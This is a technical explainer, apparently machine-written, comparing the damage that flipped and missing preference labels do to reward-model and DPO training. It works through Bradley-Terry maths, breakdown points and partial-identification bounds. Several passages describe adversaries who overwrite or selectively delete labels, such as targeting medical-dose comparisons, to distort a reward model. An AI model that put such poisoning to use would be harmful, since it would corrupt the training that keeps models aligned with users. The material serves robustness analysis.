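# Corrupted and missing preference labels in reward model training: which does more damage

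## How reward models use preference labels, and how labels go wrong or missing

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs, giving higher scores to those people would like better. Training one is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer, the reward model learns to score outputs from those choices, and the language model then learns to write outputs that score well. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

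A preference label records a labeler's choice between responses. Some labels are wrong because a labeler clicked carelessly, a whole workforce favors long answers, or somebody tampered with the file. Others are missing because people skipped the question or closed the window. Both defects harm the reward model, and how much harm each does depends on how training uses the labels.

### From a comparison to a score

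In the simplest case, a labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Many interfaces ask for more, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The label records only which output the labeler judged better, so both may be false. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such choices, has 160,800 training pairs.

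The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward gap, r_A − r_B, equals the log-odds that the person prefers A. A gap of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, and a gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Adding a hundred points to both scores doesn't change the probability, since only the gap enters the formula.

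During training the scores start out poor, and a loss function measures how badly they fit the labels. For one label the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

When A's score is 2.2 higher than B's, a label for A gives a loss of 0.1 and a label for B gives a loss of 2.3. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected output's score. The change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If 1,000 people compare the same two outputs and 900 choose A, the loss on those labels is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model's probability for A matches the observed 90%.

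The hundred people who chose B in that example made no mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* warns that preference labels are not ground truth and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. A label is corrupted only when it fails to record the judgment it is meant to record. It is sometimes hard to tell whether this has happened. For example, the same textbook mentions labelers who reward confidence in a wrong answer. Their labels correctly record what they liked, but are corrupted if the instructions asked for accuracy.

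After training, the reward model guides the language model that generates outputs, called the policy. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Another method, best-of-N selection, takes less compute and does not change the policy. The policy generates N candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

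Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same labels without a separate reward model. It keeps the loss above but replaces each score with a multiple of the log-ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*). A wrong label therefore affects the policy directly.

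### Corrupted labels

The mildest corruption is the independent random flip. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, define it as swapping the chosen and rejected outputs of each pair with a fixed probability p, regardless of the pair's content. Careless clicking comes close to this. Some systems deliberately flip labels at a known rate so that nobody can infer a person's true opinion from a single record.

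Asking more people to label each comparison reduces independent errors, but not errors that labelers share. Lambert lists several shared biases, toward long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and outputs that merely begin well. If three labelers each err independently one time in ten, their majority errs less than 3% of the time. But if all three choose a worse answer because it is longer, the majority is wrong too, and adding a hundred labelers with the same bias would only make the wrong result look more certain.

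An adversary can do more than either by choosing which labels to change. Zhou and colleagues let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then change the labels however it likes, up to a fixed share of them.

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, has two standard models of contamination, and the difference between them matters for preference data. In Huber contamination, each data point comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other distribution with probability ε. In strong contamination, an adversary looks at the finished dataset and replaces up to a fraction ε of the points. Kamath (2024) explains in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that a Huber adversary can only add points, while a strong adversary sees the sample first and can also remove points.

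Suppose that about ten of the 1,000 labels in a dataset concern doses of medicine, and that ε is 1%, so a Huber adversary and a strong adversary can each make 1% of the data bad. The Huber adversary can aim all its forged labels at that topic, but the ten or so genuine labels remain, so the reward model trains on a roughly even split of genuine and forged labels there. The strong adversary can overwrite the genuine labels, which makes every label on the topic false.

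### Missing labels

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. For a preference label, that chance can depend on the prompt and outputs, which the developer has, or on the annotator's unrecorded preference.

Labels are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the prompt and outputs or with the answer the labeler would have given. A server that loses every twentieth record produces this pattern. Labels are missing at random, a misleading term, when their absence may depend on the prompt and outputs but, given those, does not depend on the answer. This happens when labelers skip long outputs because reading them takes time, provided that those who skip would have answered like those who don't. *Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) also requires every comparison to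 have some minimum chance of being answered. This condition is sensible because, if nobody ever labels outputs above a certain length, labels on shorter ones cannot make up for the missing labels without further assumptions.

Labels are missing not at random when whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been. Suppose 100 users see an old and a new version of a reply, and 60 prefer the new one. The 40 who dislike the new version all vote because they are annoyed, but only half of the 60 who prefer it vote. The log then contains 40 votes for the old version and 30 for the new, so the recorded majority is wrong even though every vote is genuine.

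Researchers cannot tell from the recorded answers alone which of these patterns applies. Ma and colleagues discuss an income survey in which people with low and high incomes were less likely to respond, with response rates between 60% and 85% depending on income. Researchers could see this only because social security records included the earnings of people who had not answered. Preference data rarely has a second source like this.

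A skip, a tie and a non-response can all look like the lack of a clear preference, but they should be handled differently. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)*, people compared two short clips of an agent's behavior and could call them equally good or say that they could not compare them. Ties were stored as labels with half the weight on each clip, and incomparable pairs were left out of the database. The loss on a tie is lowest when the reward gap is zero, so training on it brings the two scores together, while a skipped pair has no effect on them. Recording skips as ties would therefore turn missing labels into corrupted ones. An interface without a tie option has a similar effect, because labelers who see no difference must still choose a clip.

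Skips also have causes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses artificial labelers with human failings. One labeler skips a pair whenever both clips fall below a threshold of true reward. These skips depend only on the clips, so the labels are missing at random, but the skips leave less data on poor behavior in particular. A skip is a deliberate abstention, which the system can log with its context. A non-response may instead mean that the person had no opinion, had no time or never saw the question, and the system can count missing responses only if it logged the questions as well as the answers.

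### How much bad data an estimate can bear

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far from the truth. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) illustrate this in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29 and their median is 6.28. If 6.31 is mistakenly recorded as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65 while the median stays at 6.28. A larger error would move the mean even further, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five here, and one in n for a sample of n values. The median breaks down only when a majority of the values are bad, which here means three of the five.

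If the fourth measurement had been missing instead, the mean of the other four would have been 6.285. Losing any one of the five would leave the mean between 6.27 and 6.31.

For preference labels, that comparison makes missing data look somewhat better than it should relative to corrupted data. A label has only two possible values, so no single label can be far out of range the way 63.1 is, and flipping one of the n labels on a pair changes the share of votes for A by only 1/n. A reward model more often gets the order of two outputs wrong, or the size of the gap between them, and it takes several bad labels to cause either error.

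### What "worse" can mean

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 labels on one pair favor A. Flipping a random tenth of the labels leaves about 820 favoring A and lowers the fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.5. Deleting a random tenth instead leaves about 810 of the remaining 900 favoring A, so the gap stays at 2.2. When the same share of labels is affected at random, flips do more damage than deletions.

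The difference between missing and flipped labels looks smaller in the worst case. Suppose the hundred missing labels are exactly the hundred that favored B. The other 900 all favor A, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Flipping those same hundred labels has the same effect. An adversary could also flip a hundred of A's labels, which would reduce the gap to 1.4, while deleting them would reduce it only to 2.1. Flips therefore give an adversary more control over the gap, but selective deletion can do serious damage without adding any false labels.

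A flipped label probably does more damage than a missing one, because it moves a vote from one output to the other, while a missing label only removes the vote. But the total damage also depends on how common each defect is. For example, if a service gets answers to one question in twenty and a tenth of those answers are wrong, it has far more missing labels than flipped ones.

Collecting more data helps when labels are missing completely at random. Losing half of them raises the random error of an estimate by a factor of about 1.4, and collecting twice as many reverses the increase. More data does not remove the bias from random flips, though an analyst who knows the flip rate can correct for it. A million labels with a tenth flipped still give a gap of 1.5, only more precisely. Arbitrary contamination can't be corrected this way. For the median of normally distributed data, Kamath gives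 an error of the order 1/√n + ε, in which the first term shrinks as the sample grows and the second does not. *High-Dimensional Statistics (2026)*, a review of the field, states that under Huber's model no method can converge on the true value if the contaminated share stays constant. Labels missing not at random have part of the same problem. In the vote on the two replies, ten times as many users with the same habits would produce 400 votes against 300, which is the same ratio as before.

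Last, a defect does more harm if nobody notices it. Missing labels are easier to detect than flipped ones, because a team that logs its questions can count the blanks, even if the count does not explain them, while a flipped label looks like any other. Bad data can also distort the check meant to catch it. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the outlier 63.1 passes, at 1.79 standard deviations, because it pulls the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation. Label errors can be similarly hard to notice in reward models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped 10% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and found that the resulting model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that would be hard to notice without a clean model for comparison.

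### Three ways to measure the damage

The accuracy in Wu's experiment is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training set in which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score. It is easy to compute and understand, but it depends only on which output scores higher, so halving every reward gap would not change it.

The average reward gap (the preferred output's score minus the other's) on the same comparisons does reflect such a change, but a bigger gap is not always better. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, another public dataset, the mismatch between the model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and that somewhat smaller gaps were an improvement.

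Developers ultimately care about the quality of the resulting policy, which is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires some access to the true reward. In simulations the true reward is known, so Lee and colleagues divide the true reward that a policy earns after learning from labels by what it earns after learning from the true reward itself. Theorists measure how far a policy's expected true reward falls below that of a comparison policy. With language models, researchers often need a substitute for the true reward. Wu used reward models trained on flipped labels to choose among up to 64 candidate answers, then scored the choices with the model trained on the unaltered labels. The scores show how much the flips changed the selection, but they also reflect any errors in the original HH-RLHF labels.

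How a smaller gap affects the policy depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the candidates, so shrinking all the gaps uniformly doesn't affect it. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy, the starting model's odds of producing the better of two outputs rather than the other are multiplied by e raised to the gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds by nine. Flipping a tenth of the labels reduces the gap to 1.5 and the factor to about four and a half.

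## The cost of one wrong label and one missing label in the Bradley-Terry model

Random flips bias the estimated reward gap, unlike random deletions, but both make the estimate less certain. An analyst who knows the flip rate can correct the bias but not the added uncertainty, so a fair comparison starts with how much information each label still provides.

### Random flips against random deletions

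Fisher information measures how much a label helps in estimating the reward gap. It is high when a small change in the gap would noticeably change how people vote. If n labels have information I each, the best estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 1/√(nI), so halving the information per label increases the error as much as halving the number of labels.

Let d be the gap between outputs A and B, and p = σ(d) the probability that a labeler prefers A. When d rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). A single vote has variance p(1 − p). The information is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

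$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

A label's information is highest on an even pair, where p is 0.5 and the information is 0.25, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also notes. When p is 0.9, the information is 0.09.

Now suppose that each label flips with probability h. The dataset names A if the labeler preferred A and the label survived, or if the labeler preferred B and the label flipped, so the probability of a recorded vote for A is

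$$q = (1-h)p + h(1-p) = h + (1-2h)p$$

This probability rises with the gap at a rate of only (1 − 2h)p(1 − p), and a recorded vote has variance q(1 − q). Squaring the one, dividing by the other and comparing the result with the clean information gives the share that survives:

$$\frac{I_h}{I} = (1-2h)^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

On an even pair, q is also 0.5, so the last fraction equals one and the share is (1 − 2h)². With 10% flips, the share is 0.8², or 64%, so a thousand such labels are worth 640 clean ones. If 10% of the thousand labels go missing at random instead, 900 clean ones remain.

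In their paper on *CoAct*, a method that mixes checked labels with AI-generated ones, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) prove that labels with flip rate h keep at most (1 − 2h)² of their information on any pair. Flips move the recorded vote toward an even split, where the variance is higher, so the last fraction in the formula never exceeds one. If a developer adds 1,000 labels with 10% flips to 1,000 clean ones, the total is worth at most 1,640 clean labels. The lemma gives only this upper limit. The exact shares in the following table come from the formula and are much lower on one-sided pairs.

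| Probability of preferring A | True gap | Information left after 10% flips | Fitted gap if nobody corrects for the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 64% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 57% | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 39% | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 7% | 2.11 |

Losing 10% of the labels at random would leave 90% of the information in every row and would not bias the gap.

Flipped labels distort the estimates for one-sided pairs more because the size of a large gap depends on a few dissenting votes. If 1,000 people vote and p is 0.99, about ten choose B. Flipping a tenth of the labels turns about 99 votes for A into votes for B, far more than the ten or so genuine ones.

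When flips are rare, a flip rate of h loses about h/(p(1 − p)) of the information, while randomly deleting a share m of the labels loses a share m of it. One random flip therefore loses as much information as about four missing labels on an even pair and about eleven on a pair with p at 0.9. This ratio falls as flips become more common, and at a flip rate of 10% it is 3.6 on the even pair and 6.1 on the pair with p at 0.9.

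### When nobody corrects for the flips

These figures assume that the analyst knows h and fits q to the labels instead of p. Ordinary reward model training fits p, so it treats the recorded 82% for A as the true preference and estimates a gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* expresses the same distortion as odds. True odds r become apparent odds (r + ε)/(εr + 1), where ε is h/(1 − h), so odds of 9 become 4.56. The apparent odds can never exceed 1/ε, which is 9 at a flip rate of 10%, no matter how strong the true preference is.

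Nobody would notice this bias from the standard error. With 1,000 clean labels on the pair, the standard error of the gap is 0.105. Deleting a tenth of the labels at random raises it to 0.111. Flipping a tenth instead raises it to 0.169 if the estimate is properly corrected. Without the correction it falls to 0.082, because the flips make the votes look closer to even, and labels on even pairs are more informative. The biased estimate therefore has the smallest standard error of the four, although it is off by 0.68. With more than about 15 labels on this pair, the bias is larger than the standard error.

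The shrinkage is also uneven, as the last column of the table shows, which causes errors when one output's score has to fit several comparisons. If A's true score is 2.2 above B's and B's is 2.2 above C's, then A's is 4.4 above C's. After 10% of labels are flipped, A gets 82% of the votes against B, B gets 82% against C, and A gets 89% against C. No three scores can produce all of these percentages, because two steps of 82% imply 95% for A against C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 78%, 78% and 93%, which is wrong for every pair and would stay wrong even with unlimited labels.

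The same misfit makes it possible to estimate the flip rate. With only one pair, a recorded 82% could mean p = 0.9 with 10% flips or p = 0.82 with none. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* similarly concludes that when a labeler's inattention scales the gap down, the gap and the level of attention can't be determined separately from votes on one comparison. But if the Bradley-Terry model is right about the clean preferences, the three pairs together fit only a flip rate of 10%. Otherwise, the model's errors can look like flips.

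*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses many comparisons in this way to fit rewards and a flip rate together. The method works only if fewer than half the labels flip, because a 90% flip rate with every reward gap reversed would produce the same votes as a 10% flip rate. It estimates the flip rate on comparisons outside the training set because estimates from the training comparisons are too low.

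An error in the assumed flip rate changes the estimated gap a great deal, and overestimates are worse. If 82% of the recorded votes favor A, an analyst who assumes 5% of votes were flipped estimates a gap of 1.78, and one who assumes 15% estimates 3.11. Assuming 18% makes the gap infinite, since every vote for B could then be a flip. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) raises this sensitivity as an objection to all methods that assume a particular form for the mislabeling.

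### One particular label

Averages over random flips hide large differences between individual labels. To see these, set y to 1 if a label names A and to 0 if it names B. The slope of the loss on that label with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = p - y$$

where p is now the model's own probability for A. This slope, called the residual when its sign is reversed, determines how hard the label pushes the gap up or down. Deleting the label removes a push of size |y − p|. Flipping it removes that push and adds one of size 1 − |y − p| in the opposite direction, a total change of exactly 1. A flip therefore changes the training gradient 1/|y − p| times as much as a deletion does.

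This ratio follows from elementary calculus and does not depend on why the label is wrong or missing. It also holds for a neural network, where both changes are multiplied by the same derivatives of the gap. However, it describes the immediate effect on training, while the effect on the finished model also depends on the other labels for similar outputs.

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, a label for A has a residual of 0.1, and flipping it changes the gradient ten times as much as deleting it. A label for B has a residual of 0.9, so the ratio is only 1.11. Early in training, when the reward gaps are near zero, the ratio is about two for every label. The ratios vary more between labels as the model becomes more confident.

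Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use residuals to look for influential votes in Bradley-Terry rankings of AI models. Their general formula multiplies the residual by a measure of how weakly the other votes determine the scores. Their version for logistic regression contains an extra factor of p(1 − p) that does not follow from the general formula. The ranking changes they report are still valid, because they refit the model without the votes they identified. Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader of one ranking, and both were surprising losses to much weaker models.

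Surprising labels are also the ones that look most like mistakes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calculates how reliably a flipped label can be told from a correct one when the true gap d is known and the two are equally likely beforehand. With a single label, even the best rule errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% at a gap of 2.2. The paper proves that all the flips in a dataset of n comparisons can be identified if every gap is somewhat larger than log n. For 10,000 comparisons, that condition means odds of more than 10,000 to one on every pair.

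At a realistic flip rate, dissenting labels are even harder to judge. Take 1,000 votes with p at 0.9 and a tenth of the labels flipped at random. The dataset then has 180 votes for B, of which 90 are genuine and 90 are flipped votes for A, so a vote for B is as likely to be flipped as genuine. If a team deletes all 180 as suspected errors, it removes every false vote for B, but the remaining 820 votes all favor A and the fitted gap becomes infinite, compared with 1.52 if the team had left the errors in.

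### A hundred votes on one pair

The ratio predicts quite well what happens to a small dataset. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and A wins 90 times. The fitted gap is the logarithm of wins over losses, log(90/10) = 2.20.

| Labels affected | Wins flipped | Wins deleted | Losses flipped | Losses deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 2.14 | 2.94 | 2.89 |
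| 9 | 1.45 | 2.09 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 2.08 | infinite | infinite |

Flipping one win lowers the gap by 0.106 and deleting one lowers it by 0.011, close to the predicted ratio of ten. Flipping one loss raises the gap by 0.116 and deleting one raises it by 0.105, a ratio of 1.10. Flipping a loss and deleting it continue to have almost the same effect through the last row, as in the earlier example with a thousand votes.

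So missing labels can do nearly as much damage as flipped ones if the missing labels are the dissenting ones. This could easily happen, for example if people who disagree with a popular answer tend to close the window without voting. However, losing dissenting votes on this pair can only exaggerate the preference, not reverse it.

Reversing the order so that B has a majority takes 41 flips of A's wins, or 81 deletions. A flip changes A's lead by two votes and a deletion changes it by one, so a flip has only about twice as much effect on the order of two outputs, whatever the residuals. The factor of ten therefore matters less to a developer who uses best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order, than to one who trains a policy on the size of the gap. For example, with a drift penalty of strength 1, losing nine of the ten votes for B makes reinforcement learning multiply the policy's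 odds of producing A rather than B by 90 instead of 9.

### Shrinking to zero and growing to infinity

The two extremes in this example, a gap that fades and a gap that grows without limit, are general features of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression in which the outcome is a win and the explanatory variables identify the two outputs being compared.

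*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) shows that if the original data give finite estimates, adding a fixed number of points cannot make the estimates infinite, however extreme those points are. But two badly placed points for each explanatory variable are enough to push all the slopes as close to zero as one likes, regardless of the size of the original sample. In the proof, the two points lie far out along each variable's axis and have opposite labels. Any slope that isn't close to zero then gives a confident, wrong prediction for at least one added point, and the loss on that point outweighs whatever the slope gains on the rest of the data.

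A toy reward model shows how this could happen with preference labels. Its only parameter is the number of points an output earns for each extra hundred words. In 100 comparisons, one output is a hundred words longer than the other, and labelers prefer the longer one 90 times, so the parameter is 2.2. In one further comparison, the difference is 5,000 words. The parameter stays at 2.2 whether the label on this pair favors the longer output or is missing, but it drops to 0.03 if the label is flipped. If the parameter stayed at 2.2, the model would predict a gap of 110 points on that pair, and the flipped label alone would have a loss of 110. Lowering the parameter to 0.03 adds only about 36 to the total loss on the other hundred labels.

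The example is exaggerated, because few reward models are strictly linear in length. Such extreme points don't occur in a ranking that gives each output its own free score, since every comparison involves two scores with equal weight. They can occur in a reward model that scores outputs by their features, where one flipped label may matter far more than one missing label.

Croux and colleagues also tested this on a medical dataset with 39 observations and two explanatory variables. They added one point and moved it further and further out on the wrong side. Both slopes went toward zero, and the share of observations classified correctly could fall to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They point out that shrinkage is harder to detect than explosion, because analysts can see standard errors grow when estimates grow toward infinity but have no such sign when estimates shrink to zero.

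The estimates become infinite only if the votes that contradict the trend are removed. Croux and colleagues report, from earlier work by Christmann, that replacing observations can do this. The number of replacements required depends only on the sample and is the same for every sensible estimator. For the pair with 90 wins and ten losses, it is ten, and deleting the ten losses has the same effect. False labels therefore cannot make the estimates infinite if all the genuine labels are still in the data.

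### When a Bradley-Terry estimate exists

With more than two outputs, finite scores may not exist even if most pairs have votes in both directions. Ford (1957) gave the exact condition, and Butler and Whelan (2000) state it in terms of sports teams in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The estimates all exist if and only if the teams can't be split into two groups where one group won every game between them, or where the groups never played each other.

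This is easier to check in a drawing with a dot for each output and an arrow from the winner to the loser for each vote. Finite scores exist exactly when following the arrows can lead from any dot to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that linking all the outputs through comparisons is not enough, since a chain of one-sided results is linked but has no way back. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), Ford's condition is necessary and sufficient for finite scores under any of the usual ways of fixing their zero point.

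Suppose that among four outputs, A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, and C beats D in 60 out of 100. The only comparisons between the two pairs are B against C, where B wins 50 times and C wins once. All the scores are finite, and the gap between B and C is log(50), or 3.9. Deleting C's single win, one label out of 251, makes the gaps from A and B to C and D infinite, because the first pair has then won every comparison with the second. The gap between A and B stays at 0.41. Flipping that label has the same effect. Deleting one of B's 50 wins instead hardly changes the gap between B and C, and flipping one lowers it to 3.2.

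If all 51 votes between the groups go missing, any probability for B against C fits the data equally well, and Butler and Whelan call that probability arbitrary. A computer program will still print a number, but it will depend on where the calculation started or on a convention in the software. Butler and Whelan's remedy is to first run a check like the one with the arrows, then set aside the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 and estimate the remaining scores from the rest.

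A simpler condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for the estimated gaps to be finite. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) requires that comparisons connect all the outputs and that each compared pair has at least one win in each direction. The paper shows that this becomes almost certain as the number of votes per pair grows, but it often fails with few votes. If p is 0.9 and ten people vote, the chance that nobody chooses B is 35%. If each vote has a 10% chance of going missing, the chance that no vote for B is recorded rises to 39%. If each vote instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, that chance falls to 14%, because some votes for A are recorded as votes for B. In this one respect random flips do less harm than random deletions, though the finite gap they produce is biased.

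Missing labels are most dangerous on pairs that have few labels to begin with. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A thousand votes compare the first with the second, but only one compares the first with the third. That vote goes to the third option with probability 0.27. If it does, the model scores the third infinitely higher than the first, and a policy trained on the scores picks the third, even though the vote is genuine. A thousand votes on that pair would almost certainly remove the error. So even labels missing completely at random can reverse a preference if few enough are left.

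In many datasets a pair gets only one vote. If each output had its own free score and appeared in just one comparison, the fitted gap between the two scores in every pair would be infinite. A neural reward model avoids this to some extent because outputs share parameters, so votes on similar outputs limit how large the gaps become. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately loses this limit. A reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after the first pass through the training data, and Zhu and colleagues regard pairs with few votes as a root cause.

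### What a penalty changes

The usual remedy for infinite estimates is regularization, which adds a penalty for large values to the loss. For the pair with 90 wins and 10 losses, suppose the penalty is λ/2 times the square of the gap. The next table compares the full data with the same data without the 10 dissenting votes.

| Penalty strength λ | Gap with all 100 votes | Gap with the ten losses missing |
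|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.56 |

Any penalty makes the gap finite, but none recovers the ten missing votes. With the losses missing, the size of the gap depends heavily on the developer's choice of λ. A weak penalty leaves the preference greatly exaggerated, while a strong one brings the two columns together but also cuts the gap in the undamaged data almost in half.

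The drift penalty in DPO does not limit the gap between two answers' scores, even though it looks like regularization. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero, for every finite penalty strength β. A larger β can slow the approach to that point but does not change it. Since DPO uses β to scale the scores inside the loss, the policy can still widen the gap without limit by changing its probabilities further.

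Zhu and colleagues soften the labels instead. After each pass, their method moves every label part of the way from 0 or 1 toward the model's current prediction. Pairs with many votes still approach their true frequencies, while a pair with a single vote has little influence.

A penalty can keep an estimate finite despite bad data, but the estimate may still be useless. In *Breakdown and Groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) give a penalized version of logistic regression with a breakdown point of 1 − k/n, where k is the number of explanatory variables and n is the number of observations, so nearly all the data could be bad without making the estimate infinite. They also note that an estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible.

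Penalties can worsen the damage from flipped labels, because penalties and flipped labels both shrink the coefficients toward zero. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) simulated a dataset with one relevant variable and 999 irrelevant ones, then used a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. The relevant variable's coefficient stood out when there were no outliers, but it became hard to distinguish from the others after they added five and then ten. A developer who strengthens the penalty to guard against missing dissent may lose real but weak preferences whose coefficients flipped labels have already shrunk.

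## Worst-case limits from robust statistics and missing-data theory

Even with unlimited labels, a developer who does not know why some are missing or wrong can only narrow a preference down to an interval. The economist Charles Manski derived the interval for missing data in 1989. In his example, a researcher interviews homeless people and wants to know what share have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives the proof and reviews the field that grew out of Manski's analysis.

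### Intervals that more data cannot narrow

Let p be the share of people who prefer output A to output B, and suppose a share m of the labels is missing. Among the recorded labels, a share s names A. Among the people whose labels are missing, an unknown share u prefers A. Then

$$p = (1-m)s + mu$$

The developer can calculate from the data m, the fraction of labels that are missing, and s, the share of the remaining labels that name A, but has no information about u, the share of the missing labels that would have named A. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share of people who prefer A lies between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m, an interval of width m. If 20% of the labels are missing and 75% of the rest name A, then between 60% and 80% of people prefer A.

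Collecting more labels makes the estimates of both ends of the interval more precise but does not bring the ends closer together. Molinari points out that narrowing the interval takes better data, such as data with fewer missing values. Assuming that labels are missing at random sets u equal to s and reduces the interval to a single point, 75%, but a developer cannot test that assumption with the recorded labels.

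Horowitz and Manski extended the analysis to wrong data in 1995. Suppose a share q of the recorded labels names A, and up to a share m of all the labels is wrong. The true share that prefers A could be as low as q − m, if every wrong label is a false vote for A, or as high as q + m, if every wrong label is a false vote for B. This interval has width 2m unless it is cut off at 0 or 1. If 70% of the labels name A and up to 20% are wrong, anywhere from 50% to 90% of people could prefer A.

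Wrong labels leave an interval twice as wide as missing labels do because nobody knows which labels are wrong. If someone marked them, the developer could delete them and get the interval for missing labels. Converted to reward gaps, the interval is 0.41 to 1.39 for 20% missing labels and 0 to 2.20 for 20% wrong labels.

This calculation lets the errors depend on the true answers, which Horowitz and Manski call corrupted sampling. They distinguish it from contaminated sampling, where errors occur independently of the true answers, as in Huber's model. Under contaminated sampling, the genuine labels are a fair sample, so they contribute (1 − m)p to the recorded share for A. The false labels contribute between 0 and m. Solving for p gives an interval of width m/(1 − m). If 70% of the labels are for A and 20% of all labels are bad, p lies between 62.5% and 87.5%.

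| Which 20% of the labels go bad | Width if they are missing | Width if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20%, whatever the true answers | 0 points | 25 points |
| Any 20% | 20 points | 40 points |

The false labels in the table can have any content, unlike random flips at a known rate, which would leave a width of zero.

The difference between the two kinds of error is largest when most labels are false. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels name A and 600 are false. Only 100 labels name B, so at least 300 of the 400 genuine labels name A. If the errors occurred at random, at least 75% of people prefer A. If they could have occurred anywhere, the 600 people behind the false labels might all prefer B, so only 30% of people are guaranteed to prefer A. Molinari notes that under contaminated sampling, data can still narrow the range of possible values for a mean as long as the probability of contamination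 is below one.

### Reversing a majority

Often a developer only needs to know which output most people prefer. If 700 of 1,000 people prefer A, deleting 400 of their votes leaves a tie at 300 each. Flipping 200 of them also leaves a tie, at 500 each. The majority therefore fails at 40% deletions or 20% flips. If a share d of the labels is deleted and a share f is flipped, A keeps its majority in the worst case as long as

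$$d + 2f < 2p - 1$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, for instance, it takes only another 20% of deletions to produce a tie.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) calls such a boundary a breakdown frontier. It separates the assumptions under which a conclusion holds from those under which it might not. It generalizes Horowitz and Manski's identification breakdown point, which concerns one particular conclusion. For a single pair, the identification breakdown point is more useful than the breakdown point of robust statistics, because a vote share stays between 0 and 1 however much of the data is bad.

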